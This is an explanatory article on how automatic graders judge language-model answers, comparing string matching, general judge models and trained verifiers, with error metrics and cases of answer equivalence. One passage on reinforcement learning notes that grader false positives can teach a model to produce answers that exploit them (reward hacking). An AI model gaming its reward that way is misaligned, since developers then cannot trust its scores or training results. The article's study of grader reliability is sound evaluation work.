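# Grading reworded answers in AI evaluation: where string matching and general language-model judges fail

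## What an automatic grader must decide

Automatic grading is the use of software to decide whether a language model, a program that generates text, has answered a question correctly. It applies to questions with a known answer, such as a number, name, date, formula or multiple-choice option. The people who compile the questions store this known answer with each one as the *reference answer*. The model's *response* is everything it writes, including its reasoning and its *final answer*. A *grader*, which may be a few lines of code or a second language model, returns "correct" or "incorrect". People could grade the responses instead, but they are slow and expensive, and a single evaluation can involve many thousands of responses. Automatic grading is difficult because models seldom word their answers the way the reference does.

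### One answer, three graders

In an invented example, a model is asked how long a full 240-litre tank takes to empty if it drains at 1.6 litres a minute. The reference answer is "150 minutes". In a response several paragraphs long, the model divides 240 by 1.6, misplaces the decimal point and gets 15 minutes. It then checks this result, finds that only 24 litres would drain in that time, a tenth of the tank, and multiplies by ten. The response ends with "The tank is empty after two and a half hours." This is correct, but the string "150 minutes" appears nowhere in the response.

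A *rule-based grader* is hand-written code, and the simplest kind compares strings. "Two and a half hours" and "150 minutes" are different strings, so it marks the response incorrect. A looser rule that searches for a number followed by "minutes" would pick out 15 and also reject the response, because 15 is not 150.

A *general judge* is a language model prompted to grade, or trained to score quality, but not trained for this particular decision. It would probably convert hours to minutes and accept the answer, but it might reject the answer because of the abandoned 15 minutes. If its developers built it to rate the quality of responses, it might instead return 7 out of 10, and someone would have to decide whether 7 counts as correct.

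A *trained verifier* is a language model fine-tuned (trained further, on labelled examples) to decide whether a response matches a reference answer. If the training worked, it ignores the 15 minutes, converts the units and accepts the response. The question and all three verdicts are invented, and real graders of each kind vary a good deal.

### Grading as a function

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, write the task down as a function *E*. It takes a question *q*, a response *r* and a reference answer *a*, and returns 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. They build it from two steps:

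*E*(*q*, *r*, *a*) = ψ(ε(*q*, *r*), *a*)

The inner function ε picks the final answer out of the response, a step called *extraction*. Chen and colleagues model this as a choice among candidates. A long response contains several possible answers (here 15 minutes, 24 litres, and two and a half hours). A scoring function rates how well each candidate suits the question, and ε returns the highest-scoring one. The outer function ψ tests *answer equivalence*, which means whether the extracted answer and the reference deserve the same verdict regardless of wording.

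Their ψ handles three kinds of content. For mathematical expressions, it repairs small syntax errors, unifies notation, simplifies the algebra and reconciles physical units; two expressions match if the results are identical. Natural-language answers match if their similarity score reaches a fixed threshold. For symbols, ψ standardises character codes, fonts and field-specific conventions, then compares them character by character. An answer that mixes these kinds of content must match on every part.

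The notation is misleading in that ψ takes the two answers but not the question, even though some pairs match only in context. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.5π and 90°, which are equivalent in a geometry problem about angles but not in general. Equivalence therefore depends on the question, and in practice Chen and colleagues do give the question to their verifier.

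The equation also doesn't describe how every grader works internally. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes a rule-based grader as a program that extracts part of the response, normalises it and compares it with the reference, and that can fail at any of these steps. A language model may do all of this in one pass. The definition in *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by letting the judging function receive either an extracted answer or the question and the whole response. Some prompts still separate the steps. The prompt in *Libra* (2025), for example, instructs the judge to write out the final answer before comparing it with the reference. In any design, if the reference is sound, a wrong verdict means that the grader either took the wrong text as the answer or misjudged whether the right text matched.

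A grader does not need to solve the problem, because it takes the reference answer as true, and it does not need to follow the reasoning. Under the grading prompt in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025), the judge must treat the reference as always correct, compare only final answers, and disregard errors in the reasoning. If the model had reached two and a half hours through two mistakes that cancelled out, the right output would still be 1. Conversely, Li and colleagues told their human annotators to mark a response wrong if it derives the correct result but then states a different answer.

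This is only one choice of what to measure. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, point out that if the aim is valid reasoning, accepting a correct answer reached through faulty steps is a grading error. Even a perfect grader also gives wrong results when the reference answer is wrong. If the stored answer for the tank were "15 minutes", the function would, as defined, return 0 for a correct response.

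### Counting the errors

Evaluators test a grader by running it on responses that people have already marked and counting the disagreements. Suppose people mark 200 responses and the counts (also invented) are as follows.

| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader accepts** | 96 | 4 | 100 |
| **Grader rejects** | 24 | 76 | 100 |
| **Total** | 120 | 80 | 200 |

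The 24 correct answers that the grader rejected are *false negatives*. The 4 incorrect answers that it accepted are *false positives*. *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 96 out of 100, or 0.96. *Recall* is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, here 96 out of 120, or 0.80. This grader is strict. Nearly all the answers it accepts are correct, but it rejects a fifth of the correct answers.

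*F1* combines the two figures in their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × 0.96 × 0.80 / (0.96 + 0.80) ≈ 0.87

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that agree with the human ones, is 172 out of 200, or 0.86. Accuracy and F1 are close here but can differ widely. On the mathematics questions in one of Chen and colleagues' test sets, a rule-based grader from the DeepSeek-Math project had an accuracy of about 80% and an F1 of about 12%. Most of the responses to those questions were wrong, so the grader's accuracy came from correct rejections, which F1 leaves out.

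Precision also has a weakness, because it depends on which model is being graded. Gupta and Joshi avoid this by defining error rates that condition on whether the response is actually correct. The false-positive rate is the chance that the grader accepts an incorrect response (4 of 80 in the table, or 5%), and the false-negative rate is the chance that it rejects a correct one (24 of 120, or 20%, which is one minus recall). If a grader with these same rates grades a weaker model that gives 20 correct responses out of 200, it accepts on average 16 of the 20 correct responses and 9 of the 180 incorrect ones. Precision falls from 0.96 to 0.64, although the grader hasn't changed. Precision measured on a strong model's responses may therefore overstate how precise the grader will be on a weak model's.

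*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two sets of verdicts beyond what chance would produce. People called 60% of the responses correct and the grader accepted 50%. If the two sets of verdicts had nothing to do with each other, they would still agree on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50% of responses. The observed agreement is 86%, so:

κ = (0.86 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.72

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often use kappa to check a labelling shortcut. Huang and colleagues used verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-4o as the ground truth for 8,000 responses, then compared the model with people on 1,000 examples and found a kappa of 0.93 and an F1 of 0.98. People also disagree with each other. Li and colleagues' annotators had agreement scores between 0.88 and 0.92. Small differences between very good graders may therefore be no larger than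 the noise in the human labels.

All these measures require the grader to return a verdict. Code sometimes crashes or times out instead, and Xin argues for separately reporting *coverage*, the share of inputs on which the grader returns a verdict. Otherwise a program that crashed on every incorrect answer would appear to have a false-positive rate of zero.

### What the verdicts are for

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions, usually with reference answers, and a *benchmark score* is typically the share of a model's responses that the grader accepts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two things a score may estimate: accuracy on the benchmark's own questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Grading errors affect both estimates. In the table above, the model answered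 60% of the questions correctly, but the benchmark score would be 50%. Adding questions of the same kind would narrow the margin of error around 50% but would not move the score towards 60%. For this reason, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, asks evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample.

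The same verdict can also serve as a *reward*. In reinforcement learning, a model under training (the *policy*) writes responses, receives a number for each, and becomes more likely to produce responses like those that scored high. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which the number comes from a correctness check instead of a learned model of human preferences. Its reward was 10 for a correct response and 0 for any other. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the check compared the last number in the response with the reference. Later work such as *ReSyn* (2026) uses 1 and 0. According to Gupta and Joshi, most open reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, now use this method. Unlike grading errors in a benchmark, errors in the reward change the model itself. Xin notes that a false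 negative penalises the policy for something it should be doing, while a false positive rewards it for being wrong. The policy may learn to produce whatever triggers false positives, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

### The argument for trained verifiers

Chen and colleagues use these notions to argue for a particular kind of grader. With its steps numbered, the argument runs:

1. String rules reject many correct answers, because the wording differs from the reference.
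2. General judges are unreliable when the task calls for a strict true-or-false decision.
3. These errors are large enough to mislead both evaluation and training.
4. Therefore developers should build graders for the equivalence decision, and train them on it.

To support premise 1, they describe the widely used evaluation toolkits, which use search patterns to find the final answer and compare it with the reference after limited conversions. They write that these tools can handle some mathematical notation but struggle to match pairs as simple as "one hundred" and "100". Long reasoning makes errors more likely, because the search pattern may pick out an intermediate result instead of the final answer.

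Premise 2 is based on what judge models are designed to do. Most of the judges Chen and colleagues considered, such as JudgeLM, PandaLM and Prometheus, score qualities like helpfulness or relevance. A cut-off can turn a score into a verdict, but they consider this unreliable because nobody trained the models to make the binary decision. They conclude that judges for reasoning models "require targeted training".

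They leave premise 3 mostly implicit and write about evaluation, not training. Huang and colleagues do study training, and in their experiments on mathematics, false negatives from rule-based graders hold back reinforcement learning, more so as the policy gets stronger. Li and colleagues also criticise both existing kinds of grader, calling rule-based ones brittle and general judges inconsistent, but they add that specialised verifiers lack flexibility.

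Each premise is a claim about the size of a problem, and the measures above make those claims precise. Premise 1 is about the recall of rule-based graders. Premise 2 is about both false positives and false negatives, and whether it holds depends on the judge. Premise 3 can't be assessed from an error rate alone, because it also depends on how much grading errors change scores, rankings and trained models.

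Even if all three hold, 4 follows only if we also assume that a trained verifier makes fewer or less harmful errors than improved alternatives would. These include better rules, a stronger general judge, and a *hybrid grader*, which sends answers rejected by a rule-based grader to a model for a second decision. Chen and colleagues support this assumption with test results for their own verifier, xVerify, which they compared with the rule-based toolkits and judge models available in early 2025.

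## When two differently worded answers count as the same

Answer equivalence means that two answers deserve the same verdict for a given question, whatever their wording. Several simpler relations resemble it, and some graders test for one of them instead.

Requiring identical strings is too strict, as the tank example showed. Similarity of meaning comes in degrees, and two answers can be very similar when only one of them is right. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "NP is not equal to co-NP" and "P is not equal to NP", which share nearly all their words but are different claims in complexity theory. Logical entailment isn't enough for equivalence either. If the tank takes 150 minutes to empty, it must take more than an hour, but "more than an hour" is a poor answer to "how long?".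 Equivalence also differs from correctness because it is relative to the reference answer. If the reference answer for the tank were mistakenly "15 minutes", "a quarter of an hour" would be equivalent to it and still wrong.

### The same pair under different questions

Whether two answers match can depend on the question, as with the earlier example of 0.5π and 90°, which match in a geometry problem but not everywhere. The expressions x² − 1 and (x − 1)(x + 1) are equal for every x, so either is usually acceptable. But if the question is "factorise x² − 1", the answer x² − 1 only repeats the expression given. Software that tests only for algebraic equality would accept either form in both cases.

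Whether two place names count as the same answer also depends on the question. If the reference answer is "Normandy, France", the answer "France" is complete for "Which country does Camembert come from?" but useless for "Which part of France does Camembert come from?" For "Where does Camembert come from?", people could reasonably disagree about whether to accept it.

Bulian and colleagues found similar pairs in SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. "Secondary school" matches "secondary school teachers" only because the question asked what types of teachers were retiring. Occasionally the passage matters as well. One question asks who the inventor Nikola Tesla thought would run the world of the future, and "Queen Bees" matches the reference "women" only for a reader who has seen the metaphor in the passage. When the researchers inspected 100 random examples, only 2–3% needed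 a closer look at the passage. Equivalence can also depend on the date, since "February 2022" and "4 months ago" are equivalent answers to "When were the last Olympics?" only in June 2022.

### A definition that runs one way

Bulian and colleagues define when an answer *a*₂ is good enough to stand in for a reference *a*₁, given a question *q* and a passage *c*. Both of these conditions must hold:

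1. *a*₂ contains at least the relevant information in *a*₁.
2. *a*₂ adds nothing misleading, and no excessive superfluous information, that *a*₁ lacks.

Whether two answers count as the same can depend on which one is the reference. For the question "Why is Warsaw's flora very rich in species?", the reference is just "location". A system answered "the location of Warsaw within the border region of several big floral regions", which is better than the reference and deserves full credit. If that longer answer were the reference, "location" would omit relevant information and fail condition 1.

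In mathematics, an equivalence relation must be reflexive (everything matches itself), symmetric (if *a* matches *b*, then *b* matches *a*) and transitive (if *a* matches *b* and *b* matches *c*, then *a* matches *c*). "Answer equivalence" in this sense is not an equivalence relation because it isn't symmetric. It probably isn't transitive either, since several small additions can be excessive together even if none is excessive on its own.

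The researchers asked people whether the second answer was completely different from the first and, if not, whether it conveyed at least the same information without losing anything important or adding anything misleading. They kept the word "equivalence" out of the questions so that raters wouldn't bring their own interpretations to it. Raters judged 55% of the pairs whose strings did not match to be equivalent. The order of the two answers also matters. A classifier trained on these ratings agreed with people on about 90% of test pairs, but a version that treated the two orders the same agreed on only about 85%.

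### Hard cases

One SQuAD reference answer gives a rise in sea level as "50–140 cm", and a system answered "0.5–1.4 m". The two ranges are the same, so the system's answer passes both conditions. If the reference is "150 minutes", a bare "150" passes when the question asked "how many minutes?" but otherwise fails because the unit is missing. The definition is less helpful when the question demands a particular unit or form, because it concerns what an answer conveys, not whether it follows instructions. If a question asks for a factorisation, a rater can reject x² − 1 only by counting the factors as relevant information that the answer lacks.

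**Rounding.** Neither condition settles whether 151 minutes conveys the same information as 150. Graders need a tolerance, for example accepting an answer *b* to a reference *a* when

|*a* − *b*| ≤ 0.01 × *a*

A rule that accepts any number within 1% of the reference answer is not transitive. If the reference is 150, 151 passes because the difference of 1 is below the tolerance of 1.5. If the reference is 151, 152 passes because 1 is below 1.51. But 152 fails against a reference of 150, because 2 is above 1.5. The rule isn't symmetric either. An answer of 198 passes against a reference of 200, where the tolerance is 2, but 200 fails against a reference of 198, where the tolerance is 1.98.

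One alternative is to round both numbers and require the results to be identical. This gives a true equivalence relation, but two close numbers can round to different values. If we round to the nearest ten, 146 and 154 match, but 154 and 156 don't.

The lack of transitivity does no harm when a grader compares each answer with one fixed reference, but it makes sorting answers into groups ambiguous. In majority voting, for example, a model answers a question many times and the most common answer wins, but 151 could be counted with either 150 or 152. Benchmark maintainers face a similar problem when they add accepted answers to the list of references. If the original reference is 150 and they add 151, then 152 also becomes correct.

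When a response adds detail to the reference answer, a grader applying condition 2 has to know whether the addition is true, and the reference doesn't contain the information needed to check it. Asked which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency, one system gave the reference answer, "HIV/AIDS", and added "or the use of immunosuppressive medication". Raters approved the answer. But if the question is when people first landed on the Moon, the reference is "1969" and the response is "14 July 1969", the response fails because the wrong day (it was 20 July) makes it misleading.

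The human graders in *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) followed a more lenient rule, which let them accept a response that contained the correct answer without checking its other claims, unless those claims were irrational. The invented date would probably pass under that rule. Bulian and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty for models that write freely instead of copying from a passage. In a small experiment, their classifier generally accepted more specific answers, and some of the added detail may be false.

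Condition 1 handles missing detail well when the missing words change the meaning. Asked what besides sunshine is typical of the weather in Southern California, a system answered "rain", and raters rejected it because the reference was "infrequent rain". They also rejected a match between "June" and "every June". The definition doesn't settle whether "France" matches "Normandy, France" when the question is only "where?", because it leaves the rater to decide which information is relevant.

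**Lists.** The order of a list matters if the question asks for a ranking, but not if it asks for the solutions of an equation. An answer with one item missing fails condition 1, although some examiners would give partial credit. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial certification exams, uses both approaches. In short questions with several blanks, every blank must match. On large answer forms, the score is the share of blanks that match. Three matching blanks out of four would therefore earn 0 in a short question and 0.75 on a large form.

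"Acetone" and "propan-2-one" name the same substance, and a grader with this information will normally accept either. If the question asks for the systematic name, though, "acetone" is not enough. Accepted aliases can be listed in advance. *Scientific Agents* (2026) lists them in its grading rules for a set of biology problems, with separate rules for ordered sequences, unordered groupings and numeric ranges. It still had to leave out three problems whose answers were large tables.

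Some questions have several valid answers but only one reference answer. Suppose a question asks for a prime number between 10 and 20, the reference is 11, and the model answers 13. Both answers are correct, so they are equivalent in the sense given at the start of this section. They are not equivalent under the definition of Bulian and colleagues, because 13 doesn't convey what 11 conveys. The researchers deliberately credit only answers that match a listed reference, and contrast this with a 2020 competition whose organisers had people credit correct answers missing from the list. Their definition allows for other wordings of a reference, but question writers have to add any other valid answers when they write the question. *LabOPBench* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory decisions, asks its question writers to document acceptable alternative phrasings and any scientifically equivalent routes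 to an answer.

### Written rules in current prompts

Developers who use a language model as the grader have to state in a prompt which answers count as equivalent. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes OpenAI's prompt for the short-answer questions in its science benchmark. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces *AnswerAutoGrader*, a prompt for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade olympiad mathematics. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has its own prompt for competition problems. The table applies the three prompts' rules, as written, to some of the cases above.

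| Answer and reference | Wang and colleagues | Luong and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.69 for 6.7 | accept | reject | reject |
| (x − 1)(x + 1) for x² − 1 | accept | accept | accept |
| 0.7 m for 70 cm | accept | no explicit rule | no explicit rule |
| {2, 1} for {1, 2} | no explicit rule | accept | no explicit rule |
| One of two solutions missing | reject | reject | no explicit rule |

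The clear disagreement is over whether 6.69 matches 6.7. Wang and colleagues use this pair as an example of a match, but Luong and colleagues require "the exact same mathematical value", and Liang and colleagues tell the judge to be strict about numerical values. Each rule suits its own benchmark. The two numbers are the same result in a physics problem with data to two significant figures, but 6.69 is a mistake in an olympiad problem whose exact answer is 67/10.

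The OpenAI rule, which accepts a number "within 1 decimal place rounding of the reference answer", can also be read in two ways. It may mean that both numbers round to the same first decimal, or that they differ by at most 0.1. If the reference is 6.7, an answer of 6.78 fails on the first reading and passes on the second. Both readings can allow large relative errors when the numbers are small. If the reference is 0.03, an answer of 0.04 passes either way, although it is a third too large. A capable judge may well reject it anyway, but that verdict would not follow from the written rule.

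None of the three prompts makes an exception for questions that require an answer in a particular form. Liang and colleagues list x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1) and 2/4 = 1/2 as examples of equivalence, so a judge that followed the prompt literally would accept "2/4" from a model told to simplify 2/4. All three prompts include the question, so the judge could still detect that it requires a particular form.

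That safeguard is easy to lose when researchers reuse a prompt. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) adapts the OpenAI prompt for the same science questions but gives the judge only the two answers, so the judge cannot check whether a question demanded two decimal places. For two mathematics competitions, the paper uses a different prompt, which asks whether two answers are "numerically identical". As a result, 6.69 and 6.7 would match under the science prompt but not under the mathematics prompt. The mathematics prompt also contradicts itself, since it calls for "NO" if either answer is not numerical and then gives "x+1" and "1+x" as an example of "YES".

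Rules spread between projects in this way. *Formula-One Prompting* (2026) has nearly the same list as AnswerAutoGrader, and Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, follow Luong and colleagues' approach with a different model as judge. Two benchmark scores may therefore depend on the same definition of equivalence or on conflicting ones, and readers have to check the appendices to find out which.

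### How often people agree

Disagreement between the people who mark a test set limits how well any grader can appear to do on it. In Bulian and colleagues' data, 2,503 pairs had more than one rating. The raters were unanimous on over 88% of these pairs, and two ratings picked at random for the same pair agreed 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which like Cohen's kappa corrects for chance but allows any number of raters, was 0.84.

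A rough calculation turns the 92% into a ceiling. Suppose that each rating has the same chance *e* of departing from the right verdict, independently of the others. Two ratings agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.92, which gives *e* ≈ 0.04

If raters make mistakes independently, a grader that never made a mistake would agree with single ratings about 96% of the time. That assumption is generous, since raters probably make mistakes on the same pairs, and some of those pairs may have no right verdict. The figure also applies only to pairs whose strings differ, so agreement would be higher on a test set with many exact matches.

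Graders agree less when the question is unclear. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, two of the authors graded the same responses and reached a kappa of 0.88 on ordinary trivia questions but 0.75 on questions chosen for their ambiguity. They sampled only 100 prompts for each combination of dataset and model, so the size of the gap is uncertain, though lower agreement on ambiguous questions is to be expected. The wording of the instructions matters too. Bulian and colleagues first asked raters whether the second answer could be used in place of the first, but switched to the longer question because raters were often confused about the details.

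Some published figures for agreement between people also reflect errors by an automatic scorer. For *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a second person answered 180 questions about Indian financial regulation without seeing the reference answers, and an automatic scorer compared the two people's answers. Agreement was lowest, at 80.0% and 81.8%, on two types of question where the second person tended to write out a derivation or restate the question around the same number, which could cause the scorer to miss the match. These percentages understate how far the two people agreed because they mix human disagreement with the kind of grading error that a test of graders is supposed to detect.

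### Blaming the question

Most of these cases are arguably the fault of the question, since the grader would have had nothing to interpret if the question had specified the unit, precision and form of the answer. Wang and colleagues told their olympiad question writers to rule out multiple interpretations, to give directions and signs, and to name the unit and its symbol. Luong and colleagues added "in degrees" to geometry questions and replaced hard-to-compare answers with single numbers. For example, one original question asked for all integers with a certain property, and the answer was "All powers of 2 and all odd numbers". The revised question asks how many such integers lie between 2 and 2000, and the answer is 1009. On questions prepared like this, AnswerAutoGrader gave the same verdict as human experts on 791 of 800 solutions.

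For units, rounding and requested forms, the objection seems right, and adding a sentence to the question is easier than building a better grader. However, a model that finds the right family of integers but miscounts them gets no credit under the revised question. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that requiring easily verified answers often comes at the expense of open-ended questions. If builders keep only the questions that are easy to grade, the benchmark measures a narrower ability.

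Builders also cannot reliably find all the unclear questions. For *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), two people labelled 80 user queries as ambiguous or clear and disagreed on 4. All 4 came from a group of 20 that the dataset classed as clear but hard, so they disagreed on one in five of those.

The objection is weakest where the variation comes from the response. The question "Whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806?" is clear, but the reference answer is "Napoleon's" and a system answered "Napoleon", so the strings differ. A question writer can't foresee every alias, paraphrase or added date. A rule such as "answer in one word" would create another problem, because a model that knew the answer but ignored the rule would be marked wrong for its formatting.

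## Exact and fuzzy string matching

The graders that need the least compute compare the text of an answer with that of the reference answer, without using the question. Some require identical strings. Others, called fuzzy matchers, measure how similar the two strings are and accept the answer if the similarity reaches a threshold.

### Exact match and normalisation

*Exact match* accepts an answer only if it matches one of the reference answers character for character. "The Eiffel Tower." would fail against "Eiffel Tower", so most implementations first *normalise* both strings, usually with the steps from the SQuAD scoring script. These steps convert the text to lower case and delete punctuation and articles (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*). Both strings then become "eiffel tower".

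Graders called "exact match" differ in which of these steps they apply. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses all three. The version in *A Tale of Two Error Categories* only trims the string and converts it to lower case, so "the Eiffel Tower" would still fail.

Normalisation can erase differences that matter. Lowercasing makes 5 mW (milliwatts) and 5 MW (megawatts) the same string, although the second is a billion times larger. Deleting all punctuation turns 1.5 into 15, and deleting articles turns "hepatitis A" into "hepatitis". Normalisation also fails to match some trivial variants. "S-block" becomes "sblock", which doesn't match "s block", and "Napoleon's" becomes "napoleons", which doesn't match "napoleon".

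### Containment

*Containment* accepts a response if the reference answer appears anywhere in it, which suits models that answer in sentences. If the reference is "1995", the response "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" fails exact match but passes containment.

A response can also pass without giving the right answer. If the question asks for the capital of Australia and the reference is "Canberra", then "It could be Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra" and "Sydney, not Canberra" both pass. Short references can also match by accident, as "15" does in "150 minutes" unless the program compares whole words. Some graders accept an answer if either string contains the other, so "guilty" matches the reference "not guilty". *UAlign* (2025), one of the papers surveyed in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, uses this rule.

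### Token overlap

*Token F1* gives partial credit for shared words. The grader splits both answers into tokens, usually words, and counts how many they have in common. Precision is the share of the answer's tokens that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's tokens that appear in the answer. These are the formulas from the first section, but here they describe the words in one pair of answers instead of verdicts on a whole test set. If the answer has *m* tokens, the reference has *n*, and they share *c*, the harmonic mean simplifies to:

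token F1 = 2*c* / (*m* + *n*)

If there are several references, the grader keeps the highest score. Some benchmarks average the scores, while others use a threshold to turn each score into a verdict.

Suppose the reference is "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and the answer is "FBI". They share no tokens, so the score is 0. For another question, the reference is "4 July 1976" and the answer is "4 July 1967", which is wrong by nine years. They share two of their three tokens, so the score is 2 × 2 / (3 + 3) = 0.67. No threshold accepts the right answer and rejects the wrong one, because accepting "FBI" requires a threshold of 0, which every answer would pass.

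Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, use the same agency to show how many valid forms a name can take. One is "the Federal Bureau of Investigations (FBI)". Without the article, it has five tokens and shares three with the four-token reference, so it scores 2 × 3 / (5 + 4) = 0.67, the same as the wrong date.

Token F1 ignores word order, so "Germany beat France" scores a perfect 1 against "France beat Germany". *ROUGE-L*, a measure designed for summaries, counts only the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. It lowers this pair's score to 0.33 but still gives the wrong date 0.67.

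Token F1 also penalises length. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gives the example of "The country is Sweden", which scores 0.40 against "Sweden" (0.50 if the grader first deletes "The"). In the paper's test on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, GPT-4o-mini's average token F1 was 18.7%, 36.1% and 52.9% with three different answering prompts. The prompt that asked for terse answers scored highest, and the paper attributes the whole difference to verbosity.

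### Edit distance and embeddings

*Edit distance* is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. It helps with spelling: "tumour" and "tumor" are one edit apart. But "hypothyroidism" and "hyperthyroidism", an underactive and an overactive thyroid, are only two edits apart (change "o" to "e" and insert "r"). Turning "FBI" into the full name takes 28 insertions. Because long strings leave room for more edits, graders often divide by the length of the longer string:

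edit similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer string

The table applies these measures to five invented pairs after normalisation. Exact match rejects all five.

| Reference | Answer | Right verdict | Containment | Token F1 | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Bureau of Investigation | FBI | accept | reject | 0 | 0.10 |
| Sweden | The country is Sweden | accept | accept | 0.50 | 0.35 |
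| Canberra | Sydney, not Canberra | reject | accept | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 4 July 1976 | 4 July 1967 | reject | reject | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| hypothyroidism | hyperthyroidism | reject | reject | 0 | 0.87 |

These are deliberately hard cases, but edit similarity does remarkably badly on them: all three wrong answers score higher than both right ones.

*Embedding similarity* doesn't depend on shared letters or words. A language model converts each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers, and texts that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors. The grader computes the cosine of the angle between the vectors *u* and *v*,

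cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|)

and accepts the answer if the cosine reaches a threshold such as 0.7. This can recognise "FBI", because the abbreviation and the full name occur in the same kinds of text. Unfortunately, so do "hypothyroidism" and "hyperthyroidism", and so do two dates in July, so these wrong answers will probably score highly too.

### Why thresholds fail

A threshold works only if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. String measures can't guarantee this because they count shared words or characters, which is a poor guide to whether two answers mean the same thing. A single word can reverse an answer, as "not" does in "Sydney, not Canberra", and a complete rewording can leave the meaning unchanged. In an example from Bulian and colleagues, the question is whether Nikola Tesla graduated from university, and the answer "He never graduated from the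 university" has a token F1 of 0 against the reference "no". Embeddings reduce the problem with rewording but not with reversals.

Adding references also helps with reworded answers. Bulian and colleagues scored the same SQuAD answers from a question-answering system called Luke twice, first with one reference per question and then with all available references, three on average. Token F1 rose from 87.3% to 95.0%. Evaluators can also add aliases from a database of names, but Kamalloo and colleagues point out that such databases rarely cover numbers or common phrases. Extra references also do not stop a grader from accepting a wrong answer that resembles a right one.

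### Early comparisons with human verdicts

Bulian and colleagues tested string measures on 5,831 pairs of answers from SQuAD, using the human ratings described in the previous section. Exact match agreed with the raters on 54.7% of pairs. The researchers had already removed answers that matched a reference, so exact match rejected every pair, and 54.7% is the share that the raters also rejected. Token F1 agreed with the raters on 76.0% of pairs with a threshold of 0.5, and on 82.9% with a threshold tuned on training data. BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual tokens, reached about 71% after tuning. The best string measure disagreed with the raters on about one pair in six, though it would do better on a full benchmark, where many answers match exactly.

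Token F1 also gives the false impression that correctness is gradual. In the same study, raters judged a sizeable share of answers equivalent at every level of F1 above zero, so a score of 0.6 does not mean that an answer is twice as good as one with 0.3.

Kamalloo and colleagues studied systems that answer questions without being given a passage. They took 301 questions from NQ-Open, a benchmark of factual questions, and collected 1,490 distinct answers from 12 systems. Two of the researchers judged each answer without knowing which system wrote it or whether it was a reference answer. The two judges could use a search engine. A third person settled the 202 cases on which they disagreed.

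OpenAI's InstructGPT, prompted with only the question, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgement. With 64 example questions and answers in the prompt, it scored 33.9% by exact match and 75.8% by human judgement. The examples added 21 points to the exact-match score but only 4 to the human one, presumably because they mostly taught the model to write short answers. The ten other systems scored 13 to 22 points higher by human judgement than by exact match. InstructGPT with examples was the best of the 12 by human judgement and the second worst by exact match.

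Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. It was 0.23 between the human and exact-match rankings, and only slightly higher, at 0.37, between the human and token F1 rankings.

People accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. About half of these meant the same as a reference but were worded differently. In a tenth of the 493, the reference appeared inside a longer explanation, where a containment check would have found it. Another 21% answered questions that had several possible answers, and the references often omitted a valid one. About 14% came from ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers. Better string comparison could therefore have recovered many of these answers, but not all.

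*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared string matching with human judgments for five systems on two datasets. On Natural Questions, the system that people ranked third came last by string matching. On TriviaQA, the two rankings were identical, and the scores differed by less than 5 points. One likely reason is that TriviaQA stores many aliases for each answer.

### Recent measurements

Newer studies find similar problems with newer models. Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, gave models up to five documents and asked for the shortest correct answer. They scored 171,228 answers with both exact match and a language-model judge. The two methods disagreed on 32.0% of the answers, and each time they disagreed, the judge had accepted an answer that exact match rejected.

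As the number of documents grew, answers got longer, and exact match and token F1 scores gradually fell. Token recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, held steady and closely matched the judge's verdicts. This agreement is weaker evidence for token recall than it looks, because the judge was prompted to accept an answer containing the reference when in doubt.

*A Tale of Two Error Categories* compares graders against human labels and shows that ROUGE-L's performance depends heavily on its threshold. On answers from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to TriviaQA questions, exact match was among the worst graders. ROUGE-L was mediocre with a threshold of 0.3 but among the best at 0.1, alongside a judge based on GPT-5.4-mini.

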